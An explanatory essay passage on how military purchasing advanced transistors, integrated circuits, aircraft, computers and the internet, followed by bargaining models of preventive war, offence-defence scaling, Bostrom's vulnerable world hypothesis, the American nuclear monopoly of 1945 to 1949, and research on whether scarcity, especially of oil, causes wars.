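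The armed services did not classify the transistor, and they soon became its most important backers. By 1953, Ruttan reports, the Army Signal Corps was funding about half of transistor development at Bell Laboratories, and it also paid for a large factory in Pennsylvania. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper, explains this support by citing a 1952 study, which found that faulty vacuum tubes kept 60 per cent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. In the middle and late 1950s, military buyers paid roughly twice as much per device as private ones. They also wanted devices that worked over a wide range of temperatures, which gave manufacturers a reason to move from germanium to silicon, the material of most later chips.

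In 1960, defence took 48 per cent of semiconductor sales, according to official data in Slomovic's paper, and that share includes equipment for civilian agencies such as NASA. Ruttan gives a figure of almost 80 per cent, but he may be referring to transistors alone, since the government bought a much higher share of those, according to the website History of Computer Communications. The government also bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits, which combine many transistors on one piece of silicon.

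| Year | Government share of all semiconductor shipments | Government share of integrated circuits | Integrated circuit shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 38% | – | – |
| 1960 | 48% | – | – |
| 1962 | 39% | 100% | $4 million |
| 1964 | 28% | 85% | $41 million |
| 1966 | 27% | 53% | $148 million |
| 1968 | 25% | 37% | $312 million |

These figures are Slomovic's, and the integrated-circuit shares for 1962 and 1964 are estimates. Other series differ, but Slomovic and Mowery both show the government's share of integrated-circuit purchases falling steeply. For 1965, Slomovic puts it at 72 per cent and Mowery at 55 per cent.

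The history of the integrated circuit closely fits Ruttan's mechanism. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958, using the company's own money. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, chose not to use integrated circuits in its 360 series computers (Ruttan mistakenly says it did). Large-scale production began only after NASA chose them in 1962 for the Apollo guidance computer and the Air Force chose them for its Minuteman II missile. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that many early circuits had cost more than $100 and that industrial buyers could now buy some types for a dollar. Government purchases rose from $4 million in 1962 to $115 million in 1968, but private purchases rose faster.

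Military orders seem to have mattered more than military research. The Army, Navy and Air Force each ran a programme to shrink electronics in the 1950s, and none produced the integrated circuit. The prospect of a big contract, which Mowery compares to a prize, led Texas Instruments to invest its own funds. New companies received only 22 per cent of federal semiconductor research contracts in 1959 but made 63 per cent of the industry's sales. The armed services also required a "second source" for each part, another company that could make an identical one, so suppliers had to share designs and know-how with their competitors.

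Military motives alone do not easily explain NASA's role, because Apollo was a civilian programme, though rivalry with the Soviet Union inspired it. Apollo's engineers, like the missile designers, needed small, light and reliable electronics and could pay a high price for them. Any buyer with the same needs and a similar budget could have started the process.

### Aircraft, computers and the internet

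The U.S. Army bought its first Wright aeroplane on 2 August 1909, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Wright 1909 Military Flyer*. Ruttan dates the purchase to 1907, about two years too early. The Army issued its specification in December 1907, according to the museum's *Wright Brothers, 1907*, and signed the contract in February 1908. The price of $30,000 included a $5,000 bonus, which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says the Wrights earned by flying two miles an hour faster than the required 40. The Army was paying for performance, but it bought only one aeroplane and had no other for nearly two years, so the makers cannot have learned much about production from the order.

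Large orders for aircraft came with the First World War. American factories built 14,020 aircraft in 1918, all but 29 for the armed forces, and only 328 in 1920. Nintil's *Is war necessary for economic growth?*, a review by José Luis Ricón, gives these figures and quotes Ruttan agreeing that the first aeroplanes came mainly from private inventors.

Ruttan's case is stronger for jet airliners. In the late 1940s, Boeing doubted that early sales would cover the cost of designing one. It solved this problem by winning an Air Force contract for a jet tanker to refuel bombers, and the 707 developed from that work. But the armed forces did not always recognise a promising technology. Britain's Air Ministry at first judged Frank Whittle's jet engine too radical, and he built a prototype with private money before the ministry supported him.

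Military money was more pervasive in computing. By Mowery's count, ENIAC was one of at least nineteen government-funded projects that produced electronic computers between 1945 and 1955. Federal funds covered 59 per cent of the computer research of seven leading companies from 1949 to 1959. The prospect of government orders also helped persuade IBM to go ahead with its 650 computer. It expected to sell 250 machines, 50 of them to the government, and sold 1,800. IBM's work on SAGE, an air-defence network that linked radar to computers, later contributed to the reservation system it built for American Airlines.

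The internet took much longer to become commercially useful. Ruttan argues that only the Pentagon's research agency was ready to pay for its forerunner, the ARPANET. A public demonstration in October 1972 convinced sceptics in the telephone and computer industries that the technology could work commercially. Commercial use became widespread only in the mid-1990s, after a quarter of a century of public support, which is longer than most private investors would have waited.

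### The objections of Brauer and Higgs

Two economists wrote harsh reviews of Ruttan's book, both objecting to his choice of cases. Brauer (2007), in *Review article*, points out that Ruttan left out the shipping container, pharmaceuticals and the electron microscope, which all helped armed forces but did not start as military projects. Ruttan also said little about military programmes that produced no general-purpose technology, such as the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile shield of the 1980s. Robert Higgs, in a review reprinted in Mises Wire's *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*, thinks Ruttan picked industries in which he already knew that the government had been important.

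Both reviewers also ask what would have happened without the military money. Brauer argues that scientists would have wanted to link their computers anyway. The government could have given the job to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that did run a research network in the 1980s. Higgs adds that the money and engineers could have been used elsewhere. Military research produced a net gain only if its benefits exceeded what that money and those engineers would otherwise have produced, and Ruttan himself conceded that the cost to the rest of the economy was very heavy.

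Brauer also suggests that military buyers may have locked civilians into inferior designs. Nuclear power is a better example of this than his main one, the airship. The US Navy chose a reactor cooled by ordinary water for its first nuclear submarine, and the first large American nuclear power station used the same type. By the mid-1960s water-cooled designs were the industry standard and experiments with alternatives had largely stopped. Airships carried some 40,000 passengers in Germany before the First World War, and Brauer thinks they might have competed with the aeroplane if they had been less vulnerable to gunfire. But hydrogen airships could burn without being shot at, as the *Hindenburg* did on a commercial flight in 1937.

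Much of this is compatible with Ruttan's argument. He usually claimed that military money brought a technology forward, by perhaps a decade in the case of the internet. Nuclear power was the only case in which he said commercial development would never have happened without it. He also did not think every technology developed this way. Private companies developed electric power, and for more than thirty years foundations and mostly civilian agencies paid for the research behind biotechnology. When American and Soviet defence agencies became interested in biological weapons based on the new science, they had to get the expertise from university and health laboratories.

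The wartime cost data support one step of his argument, that orders made production cheaper, but they cannot show whether civilian orders would have done the same a few years later. Comparing countries gives a rough idea. Mowery cites Franco Malerba's finding that in the 1950s American military support for semiconductors was far larger than European support and more closely tied to usable products. American companies led the industry. Japanese companies, however, built up their semiconductor industry largely by making radios and other consumer goods. Military orders probably sped up the growth of the American industry by some years, but a large civilian market could also support one.

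The case selection is harder to defend, because six successes can show that the mechanism exists but not how often military spending produces a useful technology, or whether spending the money directly on civilian research would have worked better.

### Has the military share shrunk?

Ruttan concluded that defence was unlikely to be an important source of new general-purpose technologies for several decades. American military purchasing had fallen to less than half its 1985 peak, and mergers had reduced the largest defence contractors from fifteen in 1993 to four in 1996. The armed forces were also concentrating on short-term missions.

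Research spending supports this forecast. In the mid-1960s the federal government paid for about two-thirds of American research and development, much of it for defence and space. It now pays for less than a fifth, and companies pay for about three-quarters. The Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing was roughly $140 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, most of it for engineering and testing particular weapons. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft together reported spending more than $250 billion on research and development in their 2025 accounts, although Amazon's figure includes some of the cost of running its computers.

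The change came much earlier in electronics. By the 1970s many military chips were behind commercial ones, because the military took so long to buy weapons. In 1980 the Pentagon began a programme to close the gap, planning to spend about $200 million over six years. It lasted ten years and cost nearly $900 million, and Mowery judges that it failed to meet its objectives. Commercial buyers had become so numerous that the Pentagon could no longer steer the industry.

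Private companies have financed most of the recent development of AI, although the Pentagon had supported research in the field since the 1960s. Ruttan wrongly thought that companies lacked the patience to develop a major general-purpose technology, and he predicted half a century of mostly incremental change. Video game players, rather than the military, were the early buyers of graphics processors, and bought them in large numbers long before anyone used them to train large AI models.

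Armed forces can still adopt new technologies as early as before when they fund a smaller share of research. If companies pay for the early development, an army can buy a finished product and skip the years of expensive prototypes, as several now do with AI. Ruttan's mechanism explains why military buyers once came first, but its decline does not make a long period of civilian use before military use more likely.

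### Paying for a weapon and using it

Much of what armed forces bought in these cases was never used to kill anyone. The Army used its first Wright aeroplane for flying lessons and retired it in 1911 after several crashes. The SAGE network watched for Soviet bombers that never came. Minuteman II, which gave integrated circuits one of their first large markets, stood on alert with a nuclear warhead for about twenty-five years, but the Air Force never fired one in war. The learning curve explains why the missile's electronics became cheap enough for civilians, but whether anyone launched it in war depended on what leaders in Washington and Moscow feared and decided.

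## Why the first years of a new weapon can be the most dangerous

Three mechanisms could make a weapon's first years more dangerous than later ones. Rivals arm because they cannot verify each other's intentions. A state may attack before losing its lead. Attackers may also learn to use a new tool before defenders learn to stop it. The years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, are a partial test of all three.

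### Rivals who cannot read each other's intentions

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis gave a classic account of the security dilemma, in which a state that buys weapons to protect itself also becomes better able to attack. Its neighbours cannot tell whether it plans to defend itself or attack, so they buy weapons too, and the first state may end up less safe than before. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe summarise his argument that the dilemma gets worse as attack becomes easier relative to defence, because each side then feels more threatened and more inclined to strike early.

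When a weapon is new, a government has especially little information about its rivals' progress, because inspectors do not yet know what to look for and every programme is secret. Bostrom (2019) notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. But the German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, and had given up on a large programme. The Americans continued the project after Germany surrendered. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme of his own.

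Scholars disagree about whether states can ease the dilemma by choosing their weapons carefully. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) contrasts defensive realists, who think a rival's military posture may reveal what it intends, with offensive realists, who expect aggressors to hide their aims.

James Fearon, another political scientist, finds the usual explanation incomplete. Because war is costly, two frightened governments should still be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines what would stop them. One obstacle is private information, which each side has a reason to conceal or misrepresent. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence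 and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed a mere announcement, and explaining the war plan would have helped them counter it.

A state's secret new weapon cannot deter anyone who doesn't know about it, but demonstrating the weapon gives rivals time to copy it or find a counter.

### Striking before the lead disappears

Fearon's other obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. This can cause war even when both governments understand each other perfectly.

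Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two years. If they fight now, the winner takes the prize in both years, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting. The leading state would win with probability 0.6, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to it. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. Next year its chance of winning falls to p, and the rival needs to offer it only p − 0.1 to avoid a war, or nothing if p is below 0.1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 plus that offer. This is less than 1.1 if p is below 0.2, and the leader then attacks.

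War wastes 0.2 in total, so a better deal always exists. If p is 0.1, the leader could take 0.6 of the prize each year and the rival 0.4, giving them 1.2 and 0.8 over two years, against 1.1 and 0.7 from war. But the rival would not settle for 0.4 next year, because it could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* similarly argues that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but know that the guarantee would become worthless once the rising state was dominant.

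Fearon stresses that the declining state in such a case can choose war without expecting an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. This is preventive war, which can occur without the kind of misunderstanding that drives the security dilemma.

If the cost of war in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.15, the threshold for p stays at 0.2, because the higher cost makes war less attractive now and weakens the leader's threat next year by the same amount. Once the cost reaches 0.2, fighting is worth no more than the prize the leader can have this year, so no fall in p would make it attack. A sufficiently destructive weapon can therefore remove the motive for a preventive war.

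How long the prize lasts matters even more. In Fearon's own model the two states divide it every year for ever, and the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war this year and next year, and c is the declining state's cost of war. δ is the value of next year's prize relative to this year's, and lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, p₁ is 0.4 and war costs the declining state a full year's prize, a rise to about 0.46 is enough to give the declining state a reason to attack now. In the two-year example, the rising state's chance had to go from 0.4 to more than 0.8, so smaller shifts become dangerous when a war would settle matters for a long time.

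The two-year result also depends on the rising state dictating terms in the second year. If the leader made the final offer instead, it would keep p + 0.1 and would never gain by attacking. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that war can still break out when the declining state makes the offers, if the prize recurs and both states are patient. If war permanently destroys a tenth of the prize, they fight when the chance of winning shifts by more than about 11 percentage points. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down if one side's power grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides save by staying at peace. Self-replicating factories, if anyone built them, might produce such a shift unusually fast.

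Powell extends the condition to weapons that favour whoever shoots first. A state that keeps negotiating gives its adversary the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Fearon compares this with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In a single dispute over a prize worth 1, with war costing each side 0.1, no peaceful division is stable if attacking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points.

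Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has caused many wars by itself. In July 1914 European leaders held extreme views about this advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology before the crisis. His argument is weaker for a new weapon, which can create the advantage suddenly.

### What the bargaining model leaves out

The model treats each state as a single person who knows how fast power is shifting. Real leaders have to guess, and some have other reasons to fight. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose war if victory would help it stay in office, even when the country as a whole would do better to settle. The model also leaves out allies, public opinion and moral objections to attacking first.

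The model allows only two choices, a settlement or a decisive war. A leader might instead bomb the rival's laboratories or demand inspections. A rising state can also reassure its neighbours by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did.

The simple version assumes that keeping the peace costs nothing, but deterrence costs money every year. In another of Powell's models, patient states prefer war when it would destroy less than they spend on arms to prevent it. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but still felt obliged to consider starting a war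 at the best moment.

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro add that the largest and fastest shifts in power usually come from arms programmes that governments choose to start. A state has a reason not to start one if it expects a rival to attack on detecting the programme. They argue that preventive war is most likely when the rival is unsure whether a programme exists, as before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

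Even the classic cases of preventive war are mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon finds that German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength and apparently still hoped at first that Russia would back down. He concludes that the preventive motive made Berlin more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war alone.

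### How attack and defence change as investment grows

Some writers describe the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio. For example, an attacker might need to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that the ratio can change as both sides spend more, even if the technology stays the same.

In their model of an invasion, the attacker chooses where to strike along a border. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. Suppose, for example, that there are ten possible points of attack, each with room for at most 10,000 soldiers a side, and that the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. If both armies are the same size, the results are as follows.

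| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

An army that is too small to cover a whole border leaves gaps. When both sides' armies grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can better exploit those gaps. Once the defender can cover the whole border, further growth helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

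The same pattern appears in their model of software flaws, where an attacker benefits only from flaws the defender has not found. Suppose a system has ten flaws and both sides search at random with equal effort. If each side finds one, the attacker has on average 0.9 flaws that the defender missed. That average rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten.

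Investment in a new weapon starts low, so its growth could favour attackers for some years before it favours defenders. This shift requires that defenders can hold any point they fully cover, and that they can cover every point. The second condition probably doesn't hold for missiles fired at a ship, because defensive missiles sometimes miss and firing too many at once makes them interfere with each other. In that case, the number of hits keeps growing as both sides buy more missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that swarms of defensive drones might one day cover the air around a target, but are far from certain.

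The models also give both sides the same technology at the same time, so they leave out one source of the early advantage in the usual argument, which is that one side has the weapon first. New technology can also favour the defender from the start. Before 1914, commanders failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened defence, and they planned for a war of rapid attack.

An advantage for the attacker does not always make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is strong and worst when attack is moderately easy, because deterrence is then expensive and wars are large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. Fearon adds that weapons which make total defeat more likely may frighten cautious governments out of fighting.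 For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe avoid drawing conclusions about the risk of war.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition".

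In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and no mechanism reliably solves global problems when vital national interests are at stake. People have the usual wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

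In his first example, "easy nukes", anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A few people would do it, and cities would become uninhabitable. Joy similarly feared weapons that need only knowledge.

Another example, "safe first strike", concerns governments. During the Cold War each superpower eventually had enough protected weapons, especially on submarines, to retaliate after any attack. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track, warheads more fragile and missile launches hard to detect. Whoever struck first might then have escaped almost unharmed, or believed it would, and mutual fear could have set off an all-out war. Even if such weapons were no easier to make than real ones, the incentive to use them would be dangerous. This is Fearon's gunslinger problem on a scale that threatens civilisation.

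Bostrom treats such vulnerabilities as periods that begin when the dangerous technology arrives and end when protection becomes affordable or people lose the ability to make the weapon. He therefore favours speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. If protection is impossible, however, the world stays vulnerable after the early years.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any attainable set of capabilities would make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without much stronger policing or world government. He also finds Bostrom's definition of the Vulnerable World Hypothesis somewhat problematic, because terms such as "governance" might have no clear meaning for beings very unlike humans.

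Nielsen offers this as an alternative to Bostrom's hypothesis, which he takes seriously. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, where nobody has ever seen a fire. Its inhabitants would think a planet-wide fire absurd until they understood enough chemistry to start one.

Bostrom's thought experiments show that a fatal technology is conceivable. He calls it an open question whether one exists, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does. A long run of harmless inventions cannot refute the rival hypothesis that one exists, because the next invention might be different. Since the hypothesis doesn't specify which technology would be fatal, it also gives no estimate of how dangerous any particular technology is in its first years.

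### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States used atomic bombs against Japan within weeks of the first test. Japan had no defence against them and could not reply in kind. This is what we would expect if attackers exploit a new weapon before defenders adapt. But the two countries were already at war, and American aircraft had burned dozens of Japanese cities with ordinary bombs.

The Soviet case is harder to explain with the preventive-war model. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, and its leaders knew the lead would not last, but they did not attack the Soviet Union. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the period, gives figures for the American arsenal that show one reason why.

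| Year | American warheads | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

The 1949 US arsenal had less than a third of the yield of one bomb that the United States tested in 1954. The bombs were also difficult to deliver. Until mid-1948 only some 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and these needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a simulated attack after taking over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, no crew hit its target. War plans called for far more than these forces could do. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes a 1946 plan to drop 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities, when the country had nine.

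In the late 1940s, a preventive war against the Soviet Union offered no quick victory. The Soviet army could have taken much of Western Europe. It had about 175 divisions, and in March 1949 the British estimated that the Western powers could muster about ten to meet an attack. According to a policy document that President Truman approved in November 1948, Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe in about six months. American planners expected to retreat first, bomb Soviet industry with atomic weapons and then raise an army to return, much as in the Second World War. The historian David Holloway recounts that in May 1949 a military committee reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

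Moral objections also weighed against preventive war. The historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea was widespread among planners but conflicted with a powerful American ideal of never striking the first blow, so its supporters were often cryptic about it. *Strategy for an Atomic Stalemate*, a chapter in a history of nuclear strategy, describes a similar contradiction. By 1949 Americans regarded the bomb as a weapon suited to aggressors and surprise attacks, but also as a valuable asset that was cheaper than conventional forces. Truman kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime and for a time hoped for international control.

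American leaders also misjudged how much time they had. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month. Unlike officials in Washington, the leader in the model knows exactly when its advantage will end.

It is hard to say how much each reason contributed, but later events suggest that military weakness alone does not explain why the United States held back. By 1953 it had more than a thousand warheads and Soviet forces still had few, yet it did not attack then either. Calls for an attack grew louder only after the monopoly had ended. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the case that American superiority "will never be greater than at present". Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war in 1954.

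The monopoly seems to have restrained the weaker side too. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, Stalin withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946 and dropped his demand for an occupation zone in Japan. He also pressed Turkey for control of its straits but gave up after Turkey refused with American and British support. Even in the Berlin blockade of 1948, which defied a nuclear power, he made few preparations for a wider war and accepted defeat when an American and British airlift supplied the city. According to the chapter, however, there is little direct evidence of how much the bomb influenced Soviet decisions during the blockade.

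The years after the American nuclear monopoly ended may have been more dangerous. Both superpowers had arsenals, but neither could fully protect its own, so the temptation to strike first may have been greatest then. Bostrom notes that strategists widely date a reasonably stable nuclear balance from the mid-1960s, when both sides could be fairly sure of retaliating after an attack. Before then, including during the Cuban missile crisis, American war plans leaned much more towards a pre-emptive strike on Soviet weapons in a crisis.

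### Attacks on nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, is a statistical study of how often a rising nuclear power provokes an attack. It covers 1941 to 2000 and counts cases in which a government seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear facilities, as well as actual attacks.

"Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" found that countries were more likely to attack another country's nuclear program, or seriously plan to, when the two had already fought each other, when the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. In Fearon's model, a large enough shift in power leads to war regardless of the rising state's character. These results suggest that governments also care a great deal about which state is rising. The United States did not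 consider bombing Britain or France to keep them from getting nuclear weapons, but it did consider attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964, and decided against it.

Attacking a facility is also a much smaller step than the all-or-nothing war in the model. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and neither raid led to a general war. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, in a conflict that lasted twelve days. Such attacks are too rare for precise statistics, which is partly why the researchers had to count plans. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and no rival bombed any of their nuclear facilities before they got the bomb.

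## How scarcity of resources affects the motive to fight

A government that runs short of oil, water or minerals may want to take them from a neighbour. People who bring scarcity into the argument about new weapons usually have at least one of these claims in mind:

- Scarcity causes wars.
- Scarcity makes states more likely to fight over a new technology, or to turn one into a weapon early.
- New technology removes scarcity, and with it a reason to fight.

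Most of the research below is about whether scarcity causes wars. None of it tests whether scarcity leads to earlier military use of new technology, so the evidence on that question comes from a few historical episodes. New technology has ended some shortages and caused others.

### When depletion makes a resource worth fighting over

A resource that is running out becomes more expensive, but there is also less of it to seize. Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which people cut their purchases when the price rises by one per cent. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) bases its theory of war on this comparison.

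If the elasticity is a constant ε, price varies with quantity Q as Q^(−1/ε), and total value (price times quantity) varies as Q^(1 − 1/ε). A 20 per cent fall in supply then has the following effects.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in price | Change in total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +56% | +25% |
| 1 | +25% | none |
| 2 | +12% | −11% |

Depletion therefore makes the remaining resource more valuable to a conqueror only if the elasticity of demand is below 1. For oil, Acemoglu and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01 to 0.1 in the short run, and higher but still below 1 in the long run. At 0.1, the formula implies that a 20 per cent cut in supply makes oil more than nine times as expensive and the total supply more than seven times as valuable. Buyers would not pay that for long. They would drive less and find substitutes, which is why the long-run estimates are higher.

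In the model, a country without the resource buys it from a country that has it. In any year the buyer can arm and invade instead. The more it spends on arms, the larger the share of the remaining stock it captures, and the war destroys the rest. The buyer's main gain from conquest is that it no longer has to pay for the resource.

Suppose the buyer's future payments are worth 100 today, and an invasion that captures everything would cost 300. If the elasticity of demand, ε, is 0.5, the payments double each time the stock halves. Once the stock falls below a third of its present size, the payments exceed 300 and invasion becomes cheaper. If ε is 2, halving the stock cuts the payments to about 71, and the buyer never has a reason to invade. With elastic demand, the incentive to invade is greatest at the beginning, while the resource is plentiful, so war breaks out at once if the initial stock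 is above a certain size and otherwise never does.

With inelastic demand, war may come long before the stock runs low. Suppose everyone expects an oil-buying country to invade its supplier in ten years. The supplier's oil companies would lose whatever they still had in the ground, so they pump and sell it all first. The buyer expects to find nothing left to capture, so it plans to attack earlier. The companies expect this and sell sooner still. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the "unraveling of peace". If the companies can pump as fast as they like and the buyer can capture a large enough share of the oil, war breaks out in the first year. This happens no matter how terrible the war would be for the supplier, because no single company can prevent it by pumping less.

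A government that controls all sales of a resource is better able to keep the peace because it can sell more slowly, which keeps the stock high and makes the buyer less tempted to invade. But government control can also cause a war that an open market would have avoided. The seller offers good terms only to a buyer that could credibly invade, so the buyer arms every year, and the seller has to compensate it for the expense. If that expense keeps growing, the seller may eventually prefer a war. Both sides would do better if they could make binding promises about the future. Their inability to do so is the commitment problem that Fearon described.

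Competition between buyers increases arming. In one version of the model, the amount each buyer spends on arms, for a given stock per country, is proportional to (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of buyers. That fraction is 0.5 for two buyers and 0.9 for ten. No war breaks out in this version, because the seller would do anything to avoid one, and the buyers arm only to get better terms.

From 1879 to 1884 Chile fought Bolivia and Peru over the Atacama Desert, which held the world's only commercially workable deposits of sodium nitrate. Few people cared where the border ran until around 1840, when they learned how much nitrates help plants grow. Manufacturers also used them in explosives. British farmers were important customers and did not want to switch to other fertilisers when the price rose, so demand was inelastic. Nitrates supplied at least a fifth of the Peruvian government's revenue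 before the war and about 48 per cent of Chile's after it.

Bolivia and Chile had tried something like the seller's control in the model. A treaty of 1866 divided the proceeds between them, and an agreement of 1872 provided for joint regulation of the industry. Acemoglu and colleagues think the failure of these arrangements was an important factor in the outbreak of war. However, the nitrate deposits had become more valuable because demand grew, not because they were running out. Chile went on exporting nitrates for decades.

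The other case, Lebanon's cedar, is closer to depletion. Egypt and the kingdoms of Mesopotamia wanted the tall trees for ships, temples and funerals, and loggers felled them much faster than they grew back. When an Assyrian king stopped timber exports to Egypt in the 730s BC, the Egyptians supported rebellions against the Assyrians. This account relies heavily on one 1997 summary, and the surviving sources come mostly from kings boasting about their campaigns, so it is weak evidence that cedar was the main reason for any particular war.

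### Whether states fight for oil

Predictions of resource wars have a long history. A 1921 study attributed significant economic causes to 14 of the 20 major wars from 1878 to 1918. In 1980 the Egyptian diplomat Boutros Boutros-Ghali said that the next war in his region would be over the waters of the Nile, but the war that began that September, when Iraq attacked Iran, was unrelated to the river.

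*The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015), by the economists Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner, compares the distance of oil fields from the borders between pairs of countries with the pairs' record of conflict after the Second World War. Conflict was more likely when one country had oil close to the border and the other had none, or had it much further away. Oil deep inside a country made much less difference. This pattern suggests that governments consider how easily they or a neighbour could seize a field. But the measure of conflict includes clashes far short of war, and a statistical association cannot show what the leaders on each side wanted.

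*The Oil Wars Myth* (Meierding, 2020) examines motives case by case and concludes that countries do not start major wars to get oil. It gives four reasons why conquest is rarely worthwhile. An invasion is likely to damage the wells and pipelines. The conqueror must occupy the territory for years, perhaps against guerrillas. Other states may retaliate, and foreign oil companies are reluctant to invest in occupied land. The model described above includes the destruction, but not occupation or outside powers that help the victim.

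Meierding sorted all 180 conflicts in oil-producing or potentially oil-producing territory between 1912 and 2010 into four groups. More than 85 per cent were "red herrings", fought near oil but for other reasons. She puts the Iran–Iraq War in this group, along with the Chaco War of the 1930s between Bolivia and Paraguay. "Oil spats" were minor clashes over oil, and "oil campaigns" were attacks on oil fields during wars that had begun for other reasons. The last group, "oil gambits", contains only Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

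Several specialists questioned these categories in Karam, Ashford and colleagues' *Roundtable 13-4* (2021), a set of reviews with Meierding's reply. Emma Ashford thought that the typology left no conflict that could count as an oil war, since it excludes small conflicts for being small and large ones for being part of something larger. Jeff Colgan pointed out that every war has several causes, so the invasion of Kuwait can be an oil war even if Iraq also had other motives. Meierding replied that she did not deny that oil can cause conflict, and was asking whether states start severe wars mainly to get it. She accepted that the invasion of Kuwait might be the one case where a state did. She concluded from captured Iraqi records that Saddam Hussein wanted Kuwait's oil but attacked chiefly because he believed the United States was trying to overthrow him, partly by manipulating oil prices.

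The roundtable also contains an example of how easily people see oil as the motive for an attack. Colgan wrote that Saddam's army had briefly invaded an oil-rich part of Saudi Arabia in search of more oil. Meierding replied that this was presumably the January 1991 raid on Khafji, which is more than forty miles from the nearest Saudi oil field. The Iraqis had hoped to draw the Americans into a ground battle and inflict enough casualties to turn the American public against the war.

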